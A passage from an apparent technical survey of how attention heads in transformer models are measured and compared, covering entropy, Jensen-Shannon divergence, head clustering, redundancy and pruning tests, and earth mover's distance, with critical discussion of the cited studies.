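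Clark and colleagues also calculated the entropy of the start marker's row alone. In most layers it was close to the average over all tokens, but in the last layer it reached 3.89 nats. That is 80% of the maximum for 128 tokens, or an effective number of 49 positions. During training, BERT used the final vector at the start marker to judge whether the second half of an input really followed the first. They suggest that the marker attends broadly to gather information from the whole input. This makes sense given the training task, but the entropy shows only that the weight was spread over many positions.

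Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, studied GPT-2 small, which also has 12 layers of 12 heads but uses a causal mask. Their measurements cover 10,000 Wikipedia sentences with an average length of 27.7 tokens. On average, 57% of the attention went to the first token of the sentence, and in some heads the share was over 97%. Vig and Belinkov regarded this as a default for when a head finds nothing relevant, and removed it before calculating entropy:

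1. Leave out any row that puts more than 90% of its weight on the first token.
2. In the remaining rows, delete the weight on the first token.
3. Rescale the other weights so that they sum to one.

The first step prevents a tiny remainder from counting as much as a full row. But if a head nearly always attends to the first token, its entropy is then calculated from a small and unusual set of rows. The results describe how concentrated a head's attention is when it attends to other tokens, which differs from the quantity Clark and colleagues reported for BERT.

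Even so, many heads in GPT-2's first two layers had high entropy, as in BERT. Vig and Belinkov also calculated the average distance between each token and the tokens it attends to, weighted by attention. Entropy and distance had a correlation of 0.61 across heads. We would expect some correlation, because a head that spreads its weight over the whole sentence necessarily attends to distant tokens, while many concentrated heads attend to a neighbour.

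Low entropy doesn't imply local attention. The clearest counterexample was head 1 in layer 5 (counting layers from zero). It had the longest average distance of any head, 14.2 tokens, and one of the lowest entropies, 0.41, which corresponds to about 1.5 positions if the logarithm is natural. In a sentence of 28 tokens, a head that attended evenly to every visible token would have an average distance of about 7. Head 1 finds words in repeated phrases, which often occur far apart.

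### Heads with almost no entropy

More recent measurements on longer texts include much more extreme values. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Rigid to Dynamic*, divided the heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct into two groups. "Rigid" heads have an entropy below $10^{-5}$ throughout the text, which requires more than 99.9999% of the weight to be on a single entry. The entropy of "dynamic" heads varies considerably within the text.

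However, that entry can also represent a block of tokens. Xu and colleagues wanted to process long texts faster, so they avoided calculating every row. Their method splits the text into segments and represents each segment's queries by two vectors, one with the largest value in each coordinate and one with the smallest. It summarizes blocks of keys in the same way, then calculates attention between the summaries.

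Near-zero entropy in the resulting table means that almost all of a segment's weight is on one block. Combining the largest coordinates of many vectors can also produce higher scores than any actual query and key would, and higher scores make softmax more concentrated. The threshold therefore identifies heads that behave very differently from others under this method, but a rigid head's individual token rows may have much higher entropy.

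Xu and colleagues also found that the same head can be rigid on one input and dynamic on another, so they reclassify heads for each input. They give rigid heads a fixed amount of computation and give dynamic heads more when their entropy changes sharply between segments. Because heads behave differently across inputs, a head's average entropy in a survey depends on the texts sampled, and two heads with the same average may vary in different ways.

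### Whether one profile fits all architectures

Some transformers attend broadly in their first layers and more selectively later, as the results for BERT and GPT-2 might suggest, but others do not. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, found this pattern in OPT-1.3B but not in LLaMA-3.2-1B, using Wikipedia text of up to 512 tokens. Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, compared three further models on puzzles that require inferring a rule from example grids and applying it to a new one. They fine-tuned each model once on small grids and once on large ones.

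| Model | Average entropy across layers, in nats | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | Falls steadily from 3.91 in layer 1 to 0.79 in layer 23 | Dangal and Shakya |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | W-shaped, with a minimum of 0.91 in layer 3 and a peak of 2.25 in layer 8 | Dangal and Shakya |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Starts at 4 to 4.4 and falls in the final layers | Nishat and colleagues |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | Starts at 5.5 to 6, falls quickly to 2 to 3, then drops again around layer 20 | Nishat and colleagues |
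| T5Gemma, trained on small grids | Stays near 4.6 to 6.3 through much of the network | Nishat and colleagues |
| T5Gemma, trained on large grids | Falls sharply from the middle layers to about 1 | Nishat and colleagues |

Entropy often declines with depth, but no pattern holds for all of these models. Attention in LLaMA-3.2-1B is most concentrated in the early layers. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026), which measures attention while models answer questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark, reports the highest entropy in layer 1, at 2.787, with several layers from 7 to 10 also among the highest. The most concentrated layers had entropies between 1.015 and 1.378.

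The cause of these differences is less clear. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) presents evidence that architecture matters. Two Qwen3 models of different sizes, but with the same number of layers and heads, had very similar entropies head by head, while LLaMA3.2-1B had a different pattern. But the two Qwen3 models belong to the same family, so their training may be similar too. Also, the heads in a layer have no built-in order, so matching numbers of layers and heads can't by themselves explain why the same numbered heads are broad in both models.

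The two T5Gemma rows of the table have different profiles even though they come from the same pretrained model, fine-tuned in different ways, so architecture alone doesn't determine the profile. Nishat and colleagues decline to attribute the differences between their models to architecture. They tested only one model of each type, and the models also differ in training data, tokenizers and capacity. Their entropy results come from only two puzzles, chosen because all three models solved them after training on large grids but failed after training on small ones. They call this part of their study exploratory.

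The values in the table are also hard to compare. For the two Qwen models, Nishat and colleagues averaged self-attention rows that can cover the whole prompt. For T5Gemma, which has a separate encoder and decoder, they measured the decoder's attention to the encoder at the first output position, keeping only the weights on the new grid and rescaling them. The maximum entropy therefore depends on the length of the prompt for the Qwen models and on the length of the grid description for T5Gemma. Clark and colleagues could not have observed 5.5 nats in any BERT head, because the maximum for their segments was 4.85.

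Attention to the first token can produce an entropy profile by itself. If a row covers 256 tokens, with 42% of the weight on the first and the rest spread evenly over the others, its entropy is 3.89 nats. If the first token's share rises to 91% and the rest stays evenly spread, the entropy falls to 0.80 nats. These values are close to the two ends of OPT-1.3B's profile, yet under Vig and Belinkov's rule the first row would have maximum entropy and the second would be excluded from the calculation.

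Dangal and Shakya interpret OPT's decline as gradual refinement over the layers, but their data suggest that attention to the first token may contribute to it. When they measured how attention falls with distance, they found an anomaly at 100 tokens, where their sampling landed on the start of the text. Attention there was 2.6 times as high as at 5 tokens in OPT-1.3B, and 3.7 times as high in LLaMA-3.2-1B. Publishing each profile with and without the first token would show how much of its shape comes from that token.

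A similar problem affects changes in attention entropy over time. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* reports that attention entropy rose during generation in every model tested, while the entropy of the next-token distribution rose in some and fell in others. Because the maximum possible attention entropy grows as the text gets longer, unnormalised values would tend to rise even if a head stayed equally selective.

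### Concentration, content and use

Surveys of this kind provide good evidence that heads differ widely in how concentrated they are, even within one layer. But entropy doesn't measure what a concentrated head attends to. In head 10 of layer 8 of BERT, for example, Clark and colleagues found that 86.8% of direct objects attended most to their verb, while words other than nouns mostly attended to the separator. A row with nearly all its weight on a verb has almost the same entropy as one with nearly all its weight on a separator, although only the first reflects a grammatical relation.

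In *Opening the Black Box*, Ballout, Krumnack and colleagues (2023) interpreted low entropy as a possible sign that a head is specialised and that the model is more certain which elements matter. They fine-tuned BERT to solve nested list operations, such as finding the maximum of several numbers, one of which is the minimum of another list. Heat maps showed that the numbers attended to the operator of their own list in layer 6 and to the answers of the inner lists in layer 10. Entropy was lowest in layers 6 to 11 in two short examples, and in layers 6, 10 and 11 in a longer one.

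The entropies that Ballout and colleagues present as a cross-check on the heat maps come from the same weights, so they are not independent evidence. The entropies confirm that attention in these layers is concentrated, but only the maps support the claim about operators and answers. A separate experiment on a simplified version of the task is more informative. BERT reached 86.1% accuracy when Ballout and colleagues fine-tuned only layer 10 (along with the normalisation parameters throughout the network), compared with 80.8% for layer 12. This is useful evidence about where to fine-tune, but they didn't test layers 6 and 11, so it doesn't establish that low entropy identifies the best layer.

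Researchers don't agree on whether high or low entropy is the useful signal. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) tests two opposite rules for choosing a layer in a method that generates text by contrasting the predictions of different layers. One rule selects the layer with the highest attention entropy, on the hypothesis that broad attention is a helpful cue. The other selects the layer with the lowest, since concentrated attention may reflect strong reliance on specific evidence. Both hypotheses are plausible, and the entropy values alone give no reason to prefer either.

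On the two selected grid puzzles, a model could also go from failure to success with or without a visible change in entropy. Qwen3-1.7B failed both puzzles after training on small grids and solved them after training on large ones, but its entropy profiles were nearly indistinguishable. T5Gemma's profiles differed greatly between the same two conditions.

Nishat and colleagues blocked attention to one part of the prompt at a time, over five layers at once, and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. In Qwen3-1.7B, blocking attention to the worked examples raised this probability when done in early layers but lowered it when done after about layer 13. In T5Gemma, the decoder depended on the examples from about layer 3 to layer 17. The entropy measurements for T5Gemma couldn't show this dependence because they excluded all attention weight on the examples.

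Attention that reliably goes to a type of token may also have little effect on the output. Dangal and Shakya tested this by raising the pre-softmax scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head. The strongest setting raised average attention to these tokens by 16% to 24% but had no measurable effect on the behaviour of GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B. The evidence is limited because they used only two random seeds for LLaMA, and they confirmed the increase in attention at a distance of 5 tokens but tested behaviour at distances of 40 to 90.

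## Which heads of a trained model resemble each other

Entropy describes one head at a time, so it can't show whether two narrow heads attend to the same tokens. Clark and colleagues compared BERT's 144 heads with each other to find out whether heads in the same layer are alike and whether the heads fall into recognisable groups.

### The map of BERT's 144 heads

Clark and colleagues used MDS to map the heads by their summed JSDs. The map shows several groups of similar heads, and heads from the same layer are often fairly close together.

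Clark and colleagues were surprised that heads in the same layer were so similar. Earlier researchers had found that a transformer translated better when its training encouraged heads to behave differently, so similar heads looked like a waste of capacity. Clark and colleagues suggested one possible reason for the similarity, attention dropout, which sets some attention weights to zero at random during training. Dropout can remove a head's weight on an important word at any training step, so a second head that attends to the same word provides a backup.

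The map doesn't test this explanation, though it is plausible. One could test it directly by training several copies of BERT with different amounts of attention dropout and comparing the distances between heads in each copy. Heads in the same layer also compute their queries and keys from the same hidden states, which could make their attention maps similar even without dropout.

The map labels some heads by behaviour, such as attending to the next token. The labels come from Clark and colleagues' other analyses, and neither JSD nor MDS uses them. For simple patterns, the labels and groups must agree to some extent, because two heads that nearly always attend to the next token have nearly identical rows.

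Grammatical labels are harder to relate to distances between heads. In layer 8, head 10 is the direct-object head described earlier, and head 11 links determiners such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy. Suppose that each head puts all its attention on the separator whenever its relation doesn't apply, that 10% of tokens are determiners, and that 5% are direct objects. The two heads' attention distributions then have no overlap for 15% of tokens and are identical for the rest, so their average JSD is only 15% of the maximum, even though the heads track different grammatical relations.

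### Weight on shared tokens

This example is simplified, but BERT's heads do put much of their weight on the same few tokens. Clark and colleagues found that early heads often attend to the start marker, middle heads to the separator, and late heads to full stops and commas. Heads often put more than half of their total attention on these tokens.

When two heads put weight on the same tokens, that shared weight limits how different they can appear. The JSD between two rows is at most 0.693 times the share of weight that would have to move to turn one row into the other. If both heads put at least half of their weight on the same separator, their JSD can't exceed 0.347, however they distribute the rest. Because the favoured tokens change with depth, they could make heads in the same layer look more alike and heads in distant layers look more different. Recalculating the distances without special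 tokens and punctuation would show how much of the grouping by layer remains.

A partial check comes from *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT* (Sharma and Fard, 2022), which trained BERT-base from scratch on about 165,000 samples of Java code with the comments removed. The paper gives the JSD between all pairs of heads in a 144-by-144 table, which avoids the distortions of projecting the heads onto a map. Heads in the middle layers differed more than those in the lower and upper layers.

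In this model, the start marker and separator each received an average weight of at most about 0.10, compared with up to about 0.6 for English text. Sharma and Fard nevertheless found slightly lower divergences between heads trained on Java than between heads trained on English, and they suggest that repeated tokens and syntax in code may be responsible. If shared weight on the markers were the main reason that heads look alike, we would expect the Java heads to be further apart.

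However, the Java model also concentrates its attention on certain kinds of token. Identifiers (the names of variables, functions and classes) received 30% to 45% of the attention in most layers, and much of the rest went to punctuation such as semicolons and brackets. The two models also differ in vocabulary and training data. The comparison is therefore evidence against BERT's special markers as a general explanation for similar heads, but heads could still be similar because they give weight to the same other tokens.

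### Clusters by the reach of attention

JSD treats two heads as similar only if they attend to the same tokens. Guan, Leng and colleagues (2020), in *How Far Does BERT Look At*, grouped heads by how far their attention reaches instead. They studied a version of BERT-large fine-tuned to answer questions from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages. It has 24 layers of 16 heads, or 384 in total. Their procedure was as follows:

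1. For each head, measure the average weight on the start marker, the separator, commas and full stops.
2. Measure the weight that each token puts on itself.
3. Divide the remaining weight into 16 bands by distance from the attending token, counting both directions together.
4. Average these 21 numbers over 1,000 inputs, so that each head has one list.
5. Divide the lists into four clusters with k-means, which assigns each list to the cluster with the nearest mean.

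"Dense" heads spread their attention over long distances and appear mainly in the early layers. "Diagonal" heads attend to nearby tokens and appear in almost every layer. "Vertical" heads put most of their weight on special tokens and punctuation, and are most common in the upper layers. A mixed type, "dense and vertical", occurs mainly in the middle layers.

Two heads in the same cluster can have a very high JSD, because the clusters group heads by their general pattern of attention, while JSD compares the tokens that receive it. The distance bands don't record direction, so a head that always attends to the previous token and one that always attends to the next have almost the same 21 numbers and would both be diagonal heads. But the JSD between them is at its maximum, because their rows don't overlap.

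When Guan and colleagues repeated the clustering on random halves of the data, about 94% to 96% of the assignments stayed the same, so the groups probably don't depend on a few unusual inputs. This doesn't show that four is the natural number of clusters, because k-means produces as many clusters as the researcher requests, and the results were also stable with three or five. They chose four partly because they could interpret the resulting patterns.

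### Diversity within a layer

A single number, the JSD among the heads, can also describe how much the heads in a layer differ. It equals the entropy of the averaged attention minus the mean entropy per head, so a researcher who reports both entropies has also reported the JSD.

A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and treats them as tokens. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (Nozawa, Lin and Ng, 2026) starts from DINOv2, a method that trains a "student" network to match the output of a "teacher" network without labels. In the original DINOv2, the last layer's heads mostly attended to the centre of the image.

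They added two training objectives to make the heads cover different regions. Both use a random box in the image. In the first, the student keeps only the five last-layer heads with the most attention inside the box and learns to match the teacher's output for a crop of that box. In the second, the student keeps the five heads with the most attention outside the box, while the teacher processes the image with the box hidden.

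| Normalised entropy | Original DINOv2 | With both new objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy per head | 0.8841 | 0.7492 |
| Entropy of head-averaged attention | 0.9265 | 0.9166 |
| Difference (JSD among heads) | 0.0424 | 0.1674 |

The last row follows from the other two. Individual heads became narrower while their average stayed broad, so the JSD among them rose about fourfold. If every head had narrowed its attention to the same central patches, the entropy of the average would have fallen too. If the rows cover the 196 patches of the 224-pixel images, the JSD increased from 0.22 to 0.88 nats, or from 8% to 32% of the maximum for 16 heads. The heads became much more diverse but still overlapped considerably.

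More diverse heads gave more useful attention maps, but they did not improve the model at every task. Nozawa and colleagues separated foreground from background by applying a threshold to the averaged attention map. The mean overlap with the correct regions rose from 63.67% to 67.29% on one dataset and from 58.10% to 60.68% on another. This test uses the attention map directly, so it mainly measures whether the map follows the objects. When Nozawa and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the network's features to label regions, neither large model had a clear advantage. When they used a linear classifier to label whole images, accuracy fell slightly from 82.6% to 81.8%.

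### Heads in adjacent layers

Matching heads by number can also hide similarities between layers, because the numbering is arbitrary in an ordinary transformer. Suppose layer 1 contains heads A and B from the earlier worked example, and layer 2 contains the same patterns in reverse order. Comparing heads with the same number gives a JSD of 0.253 for both pairs, although each head has an exact counterpart in the other layer. If we swap the two heads in layer 2 along with all their parameters, the model's output stays the same, but both JSDs fall to zero.

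He, Ravula and colleagues (2020), in *RealFormer*, compared equally numbered heads in a model where the numbers do matter. In RealFormer, each head adds the scores of the same-numbered head in the previous layer to its own before applying softmax:

$$\text{scores}_i^{(L)} = \frac{Q_i^{(L)} K_i^{(L)\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + \text{scores}_i^{(L-1)}$$

RealFormer adds each head's raw attention scores to those of the same-numbered head in the next layer. Head 3 in layer 5 therefore builds on head 3 in layer 4, and reordering the heads in only one layer would change the model. Ruining He and colleagues trained BERT-base with and without this connection, then calculated the JSD between same-numbered heads in adjacent layers for every token in 8,192 held-out examples. The divergences were considerably lower in RealFormer, especially in the middle layers. Their charts mark pairs with a median above 0.75.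 JSD can't exceed ln 2 (about 0.69) in nats, so the values are probably in bits.

He and colleagues explain that the ordinary model's values are only a reference, because its adjacent heads have no natural correspondence. The comparison shows that connected heads in RealFormer are more alike than arbitrarily paired heads in an ordinary BERT, but ordinary BERT may still have similar heads in adjacent layers. To find out, we would need to match each head with its closest counterpart, as Wu and colleagues did when comparing layers. RealFormer's design should also produce low divergence, since each head inherits scores from the connected head in the previous layer.

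The same experiment gives some evidence about sharing attention between layers. Sharing scores in this way didn't reduce accuracy at predicting masked words:

| Model size | Ordinary BERT | RealFormer |
|---|---|---|
| Base, 110 million parameters | 70.20% | 70.42% |
| Large, 340 million | 73.64% | 73.94% |
| xLarge, 1 billion | 73.72% | 74.76% |

But RealFormer shares attention only partially. Every layer still calculates its own queries and keys and can correct the scores it receives from the previous layer, so the method saves no computation. Training the base model took 23 hours instead of 20 on the same hardware. A model that copied whole maps from one layer to the next would avoid much of this work but couldn't correct them, and RealFormer's results don't show how much accuracy it would lose.

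### From similar maps to redundant heads

Several of these researchers take similar attention maps as a sign that heads are redundant. Clark and colleagues write of "apparent redundancy", while Sharma and Fard conclude that some heads in their Java model don't learn unique information, so a smaller model might perform as well. A head is redundant if the model performs about as well when only that head is removed. Similar maps alone don't establish this, because each head also has its own value vectors.

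Suppose that two heads in a layer have exactly the same attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$. Their combined contribution at position $i$ is

$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\left(O_1 v_j^{(1)} + O_2 v_j^{(2)}\right)$$

where $v_j^{(1)}$ and $v_j^{(2)}$ are the two heads' value vectors, and $O_1$ and $O_2$ are the parts of the layer's output matrix that apply to them. The model could calculate the weights once and use them for both heads, but removing the second head would also remove $O_2 v_j^{(2)}$. Identical maps therefore make one of the *maps* redundant, not necessarily one of the *heads*. He and colleagues likewise note that a head can be useful even if its attention is identical to that of its counterpart in the previous layer.

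Guan and colleagues' experiments on their four clusters show that similarity between heads reveals little about their importance. In one test, they removed all the heads in one cluster by setting their weights to zero, without retraining the model. In another, they kept the heads but made their attention uniform. The unmodified model answered 82.85% of the SQuAD questions correctly.

| Cluster | Share of heads | Accuracy after removal | Accuracy with even attention |
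|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 26% | 79.92% | 74.68% |
| Diagonal | 26% | 4.59% | 1.27% |
| Dense and vertical | 34% | 73.33% | 9.13% |
| Vertical | 13% | 81.42% | 53.17% |

The dense and diagonal clusters are about the same size, but removing the dense heads lowered performance by 3 percentage points, while removing the diagonal heads made the model useless. A head is therefore not dispensable just because it belongs to a large group of similar heads. The collapse also doesn't prove that every diagonal head is necessary. If 100 heads do the same job, removing 90 might change very little, even though removing all of them eliminates the job. To measure redundancy within a cluster, Guan and colleagues would have had to keep a few of its heads and remove the rest.

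The vertical heads show especially clearly the difference between a head's attention map and what it contributes. Removing them lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, but making their attention even lowered it by almost 30. This fits the view that heads attend to separators when they have little to add, since even attention would force them to bring in information from every token. Guan and colleagues call the exact weights of dense heads trivial because making their attention even lowered accuracy by less than 10 points. But the model did better with the dense heads removed than with their attention made even, so the uneven weights seem to matter.

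Uniform attention is also a crude way to make many heads share one map. A fairer test of whether the heads in a cluster need separate maps would be to give them all the cluster's average map, or the map of one of its members.

In *VTrans*, Dutta, Gupta and Agarwal (2024) looked for redundancy by comparing head maps before and after pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller. Their method learns which parts of BERT to remove for a given task while training the rest to imitate the original. They applied Clark and colleagues' combination of JSD and MDS to BERT-base and a pruned version half its size, using sentences from film reviews.

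In the full model, heads from layers 1 to 4 formed one close group and heads from layers 9 to 12 another. Pruning removed layer 12, and the surviving heads in layers 1 to 4 and 8 to 11 were more widely scattered. Dutta and colleagues took this to confirm that their method removes redundant heads. In a separate test that pruned only heads, keeping about 30% of them was enough to maintain performance on this task.

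That test is good evidence that the model can do without many heads after retraining, but it doesn't show that similarity identifies which ones. The method removed heads based on their effect on the training objective, not their distance from other heads. Many of the removed heads attended mainly to special tokens or the current token, or spread their attention broadly. The model may therefore have lost little because these heads contributed little, rather than because other heads duplicated them.

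The scattered map is also hard to interpret. Removing heads at random would make it look sparser too, and the additional training changed the surviving heads. They now put much less weight on special tokens, which allows larger divergences between them. Dutta and colleagues could separate the effect of selection from that of retraining by looking up the surviving heads in the original model's JSD table. If pruning removed near-duplicates, the survivors should already be further apart in that table than randomly chosen sets with the same number of heads from each layer.

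## Comparing attention across inputs, checkpoints and models

A map of head distances compares different heads on the same text. Researchers can also hold the head fixed and change something else, such as the input, the model's parameters or the whole model. If only one thing changes, that change must cause any difference between the two attention maps. The hard parts are deciding which entries of the two maps correspond and how large a difference must be to be meaningful.

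### How much a head depends on the text

Some heads attend to the previous token whatever the words are. To separate these heads from ones that respond to content, Vig and Belinkov defined a measure called attention variability. For each head of GPT-2 small, they averaged the weight from position $i$ to position $j$ over all sentences, which gives $\bar\alpha_{ij}$. They then measured how far individual sentences $x$ depart from that average:

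$$\text{variability} = \frac{\sum_x \sum_i \sum_{j \le i} \left|\alpha_{ij}(x) - \bar\alpha_{ij}\right|}{2 \sum_x \sum_i \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}(x)}$$

The result lies between 0 and 1. If the weights in every row sum to one, it is the average share of weight that would have to move to turn a row into the head's average row. For example, suppose a head at the fourth position puts all its weight on the second token in half the sentences and on the third token in the rest. The average row has 0.5 on each of these tokens, so half the weight would have to move in every sentence, and the variability at this position is 0.5.

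Vig and Belinkov had removed the weight on the first token, so the remaining weights no longer summed to one and they could not use JSD to compare a row with the average row. They also decided against the variance, because most of the remaining weights are close to zero, which makes the variance tiny even for heads that respond strongly to content.

Removing the first token also makes variability depend on whether a head is active, as well as where it attends. Suppose a head attends to the previous token in one sentence out of ten and to the first token in the others. Its variability is high (0.9) because its average weight on the previous token is only 0.1, even though that is the only other position it attends to.

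Head 11 in layer 4, which attends to the previous token, had the lowest variability, 0.004. Its attention also agreed best with grammar, with 42% of it connecting tokens that have a direct grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object. The share is this high because a token in this corpus has a 42% chance of being related to its neighbour. A head can therefore match grammar better than any other head without responding to the words. Before claiming that a head has learned a grammatical relation, researchers should check how well a rule based only on position would do.

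### Matching positions between two inputs

Variability compares each sentence's attention with an average. Often we want to know something narrower, such as how attention changes when "the film was dull" becomes "the film was not dull". In a model without a causal mask, the row for "dull" has four weights in the first sentence and five in the second. To calculate a JSD between the two rows, we have to decide which weights correspond.

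One option is to match the words and give "not" a weight of zero in the shorter sentence. Another is to match positions by their distance from "dull". The choice can reverse the result:

| Head | JSD, matching words | JSD, matching distances |
|---|---|---|
| Always attends to the previous token | 0.693 | 0 |
| Always attends to "film" | 0 | 0.693 |

Neither method is wrong. Each one builds in an assumption about what it means for a head to do the same thing twice.

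A minimal pair, two inputs that differ in one word and have the same number of tokens, avoids the problem because every position has an obvious counterpart. A template such as "the [noun] was [adjective]" does the same for many inputs, if each slot always takes the same number of tokens. These inputs cover only a narrow range of sentences, and a head may behave differently in ordinary text.

When two inputs have to differ in length, researchers can limit the comparison to the words they share. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2023) did this in *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* with the pretrained language model LLaMA and two versions trained further to follow instructions, Alpaca and Vicuna. They presented sentences from science articles alone and then after an instruction such as "Please translate this sentence into German:". Both times, they kept only the attention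 within the original sentence and rescaled it to sum to one. This can make the comparison depend on very little of the original attention. If 0.95 of a row's weight is on the instruction, only the other 0.05 is compared, so it helps to report how much weight was left out.

Even a well-matched pair needs a baseline, because almost any change of wording shifts attention a little. If replacing "dull" with "superb" produces a JSD of 0.05, we need the JSD from replacing "dull" with "boring" to judge whether the shift reflects the reversed opinion. Synonyms with the same number of tokens make a good control, but freer paraphrases require matching positions again, which is difficult.

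When Gao and colleagues put an instruction before a sentence, LLaMA's attention to the sentence changed mainly in the early layers. In Alpaca and Vicuna, the change persisted in the deeper layers and even grew. As a control, they used a prefix of five random words, "Cigarette first steel convenience champion." It did not produce this pattern, so the extra words alone don't explain it. However, the random prefix is also ungrammatical, so a fluent sentence that isn't an instruction would be a stricter control.

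### When distance should count

JSD ignores the distance between positions, so it is 0.693 whether a head moves all its weight to the next word or to the far end of the text.

Earth mover's distance (EMD) takes distance into account. It treats the weights as piles of earth and finds the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance. For positions on a line, one step apart, it has a simple formula:

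$$\mathrm{EMD}(P,Q) = \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \left| \sum_{i=1}^{k} (p_i - q_i) \right|$$

Head A in the earlier example had the weights (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Turning them into (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) requires moving 0.6 of the weight by one position, so the EMD is 0.6. Turning them into head B's weights, (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7), requires moving 0.6 by three positions, so the EMD is 1.8. The JSD is 0.253 in both cases.

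Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Entropy- and Distance-Based Predictors From GPT-2 Attention Patterns Predict Reading Times*, applied EMD to successive rows of the same map. They reasoned that redirecting attention takes effort, so people should read more slowly at words where GPT-2's attention shifts a lot. They compared each row in the last layer of GPT-2 small with the row before it, dividing distances by the number of preceding tokens. They tested whether the size of the shift helped predict reading times in two datasets. In one, 181 people read stories at their own pace. In the other, 10 people read newspaper editorials while a device tracked their eyes. They controlled for word length, word frequency and surprisal, which is higher for words that GPT-2 gave a low probability.

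EMD was the least reliable of their measures. They tried it with the raw attention weights and with two versions that also reflect the size of the vector each position contributes. On each dataset, one of the three versions didn't improve the predictions. The best measure of change was Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between two rows, which doesn't account for how far the weight moves. An increase of one standard deviation in its best version added 6.59 milliseconds to the predicted reading time in the stories, compared with 2.82 for surprisal. In the eye-tracking data, it added 1.05 milliseconds, compared with 3.81 for surprisal.

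This result depends on how EMD scales distance, so it doesn't show that distance is unimportant in attention maps. Oh and Schuler suggest that a better-founded scale might make EMD more robust. With 500 preceding tokens, their EMD is 0.02 if all the weight moves back by ten words and 1 if it all moves from the latest word to the first token. Since GPT-2 puts so much weight on the first token, their EMD may largely measure how much weight moves to and from that token.

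The measure that best predicts human reading times may not best describe the model. A head that always attends to the previous token shifts its attention by one position at every word. Manhattan distance is at its maximum of 2 each time, although the head keeps doing the same thing. EMD is close to zero, which seems a better description of this head.

Reducing how far attention moves can help or hurt a model, depending on how it is done. Kim and Lee (2019), in *Learning Dynamics of Attention*, measured how far the focus of an image-question model drifts over its reasoning steps. When they changed the model so that its attention scores evolve continuously, it drifted less, and with 4 steps it matched the 98.9% accuracy the original reached with 12. But when they only penalised drift during training, performance fell significantly at every penalty strength they tried.

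### Before and after fine-tuning

Two checkpoints of the same model are easier to compare than two inputs. Both checkpoints can process the same text, so the token positions match. The heads match too, because head 3 in layer 5 of the fine-tuned model started out as head 3 in layer 5 of the original.

Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Learning Dynamics of BERT Fine-Tuning*, used this to find out which layers change when BERT-large is fine-tuned on tasks such as judging the sentiment of film reviews and detecting paraphrases. For each layer, they averaged the JSD between old and new rows over all tokens, heads and examples. Attention hardly changed in the lower and middle layers but changed drastically in the last layers. Wu and colleagues also found that the top layers changed most in BERT and XLNet, another transformer, even though they matched each head to its most similar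 counterpart instead of the one with the same number.

To see how much of the change was specific to a single training run, Hao and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the model on each dataset with different random seeds. (Wiegreffe and Pinter used variation between seeds as a baseline for LSTM classifiers.) On the two larger datasets, the copies had similar attention in the lower and middle layers but diverged in the last ones. On the smaller paraphrase dataset, they already diverged at layer 9. The last layers change most, but the task doesn't require all of that change, since two copies can learn the same task with different attention.

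Hao and colleagues also tested whether the changes affect the model's final vectors by restoring the original parameters of a fine-tuned model one layer at a time. Restoring any layer from 0 to 10 had little effect on the output of the last layer, while restoring later layers changed it more. This supports the conclusion from JSD, although they measured the similarity of vectors and not accuracy. Wu and colleagues froze the lower layers during fine-tuning and got performance comparable to fine-tuning the whole network.

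JSD shows which layers' attention changed, but the cause may be in an earlier layer. Each layer computes its queries and keys from the hidden states it receives, so a change in layer 15 can alter the attention maps of every layer above it, even if those layers keep their original parameters. Differences can therefore accumulate with depth, and a layer's JSD doesn't measure how much its own parameters have changed.

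### The same head through continued training

Attention maps can change even when training does not change any of the attention matrices. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) mainly studied whether a few wide heads, with more numbers in each query, key and value, find information in long texts better than many narrow ones. They trained models with 0.6 billion parameters on texts of 4,096 tokens, then continued training on texts of 262,144 tokens. They ran the continued training in two versions, one with the query, key, value and output matrices frozen and one in which all parameters could change.

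They then compared each head's attention row before and after continued training, for the same layer, text and answer token. They compared the entropy of the two rows and computed a rank correlation between them. For the correlation, they ranked the visible tokens by attention weight and treated all ranks beyond 10,000 as equal. This measure ignores the sizes of the weights. If a head raises the weight on its top token from 0.4 to 0.9 and the order of the tokens stays the same, the correlation is 1, while JSD would show a large change.

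Entropy fell even with the matrices frozen, and fell further when all parameters could change. The order of the tokens also changed in both cases, and again more with everything trainable. The extra movement didn't correspond to a larger advantage for wide heads, however. The table gives the change in the average retrieval score, out of 100:

| Numbers per query or key | Gain with attention matrices frozen | Further gain with all parameters trainable |
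|---|---|---|
| 128 | −0.01 | 2.19 |
| 256 | 3.97 | 1.85 |
| 512 | 7.35 | 2.32 |

Models with wide heads gained more from training with the attention matrices fixed, and updating those matrices raised each of the three models' scores by about two points. The attention measures didn't explain this. After continued training, the models with 256 and 512 numbers had similar average entropies, although they scored 35.5 and 41.2. On texts of about 64,000 tokens, the model with 256 reordered its tokens more than the model with 512 but was worse at retrieval.

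Tokui and colleagues conclude from indirect evidence that the advantage probably comes from how the other components, such as embeddings and MLPs, adapt during training. The scores varied between the three runs of each model, with standard deviations of 3.6 to 7.8 points, so the exact gaps are uncertain. At 3 billion parameters, with one run per model, the widest heads again did best. More generally, a precise measurement of how far a head's attention moved may not explain the model's gains.

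### Models trained separately

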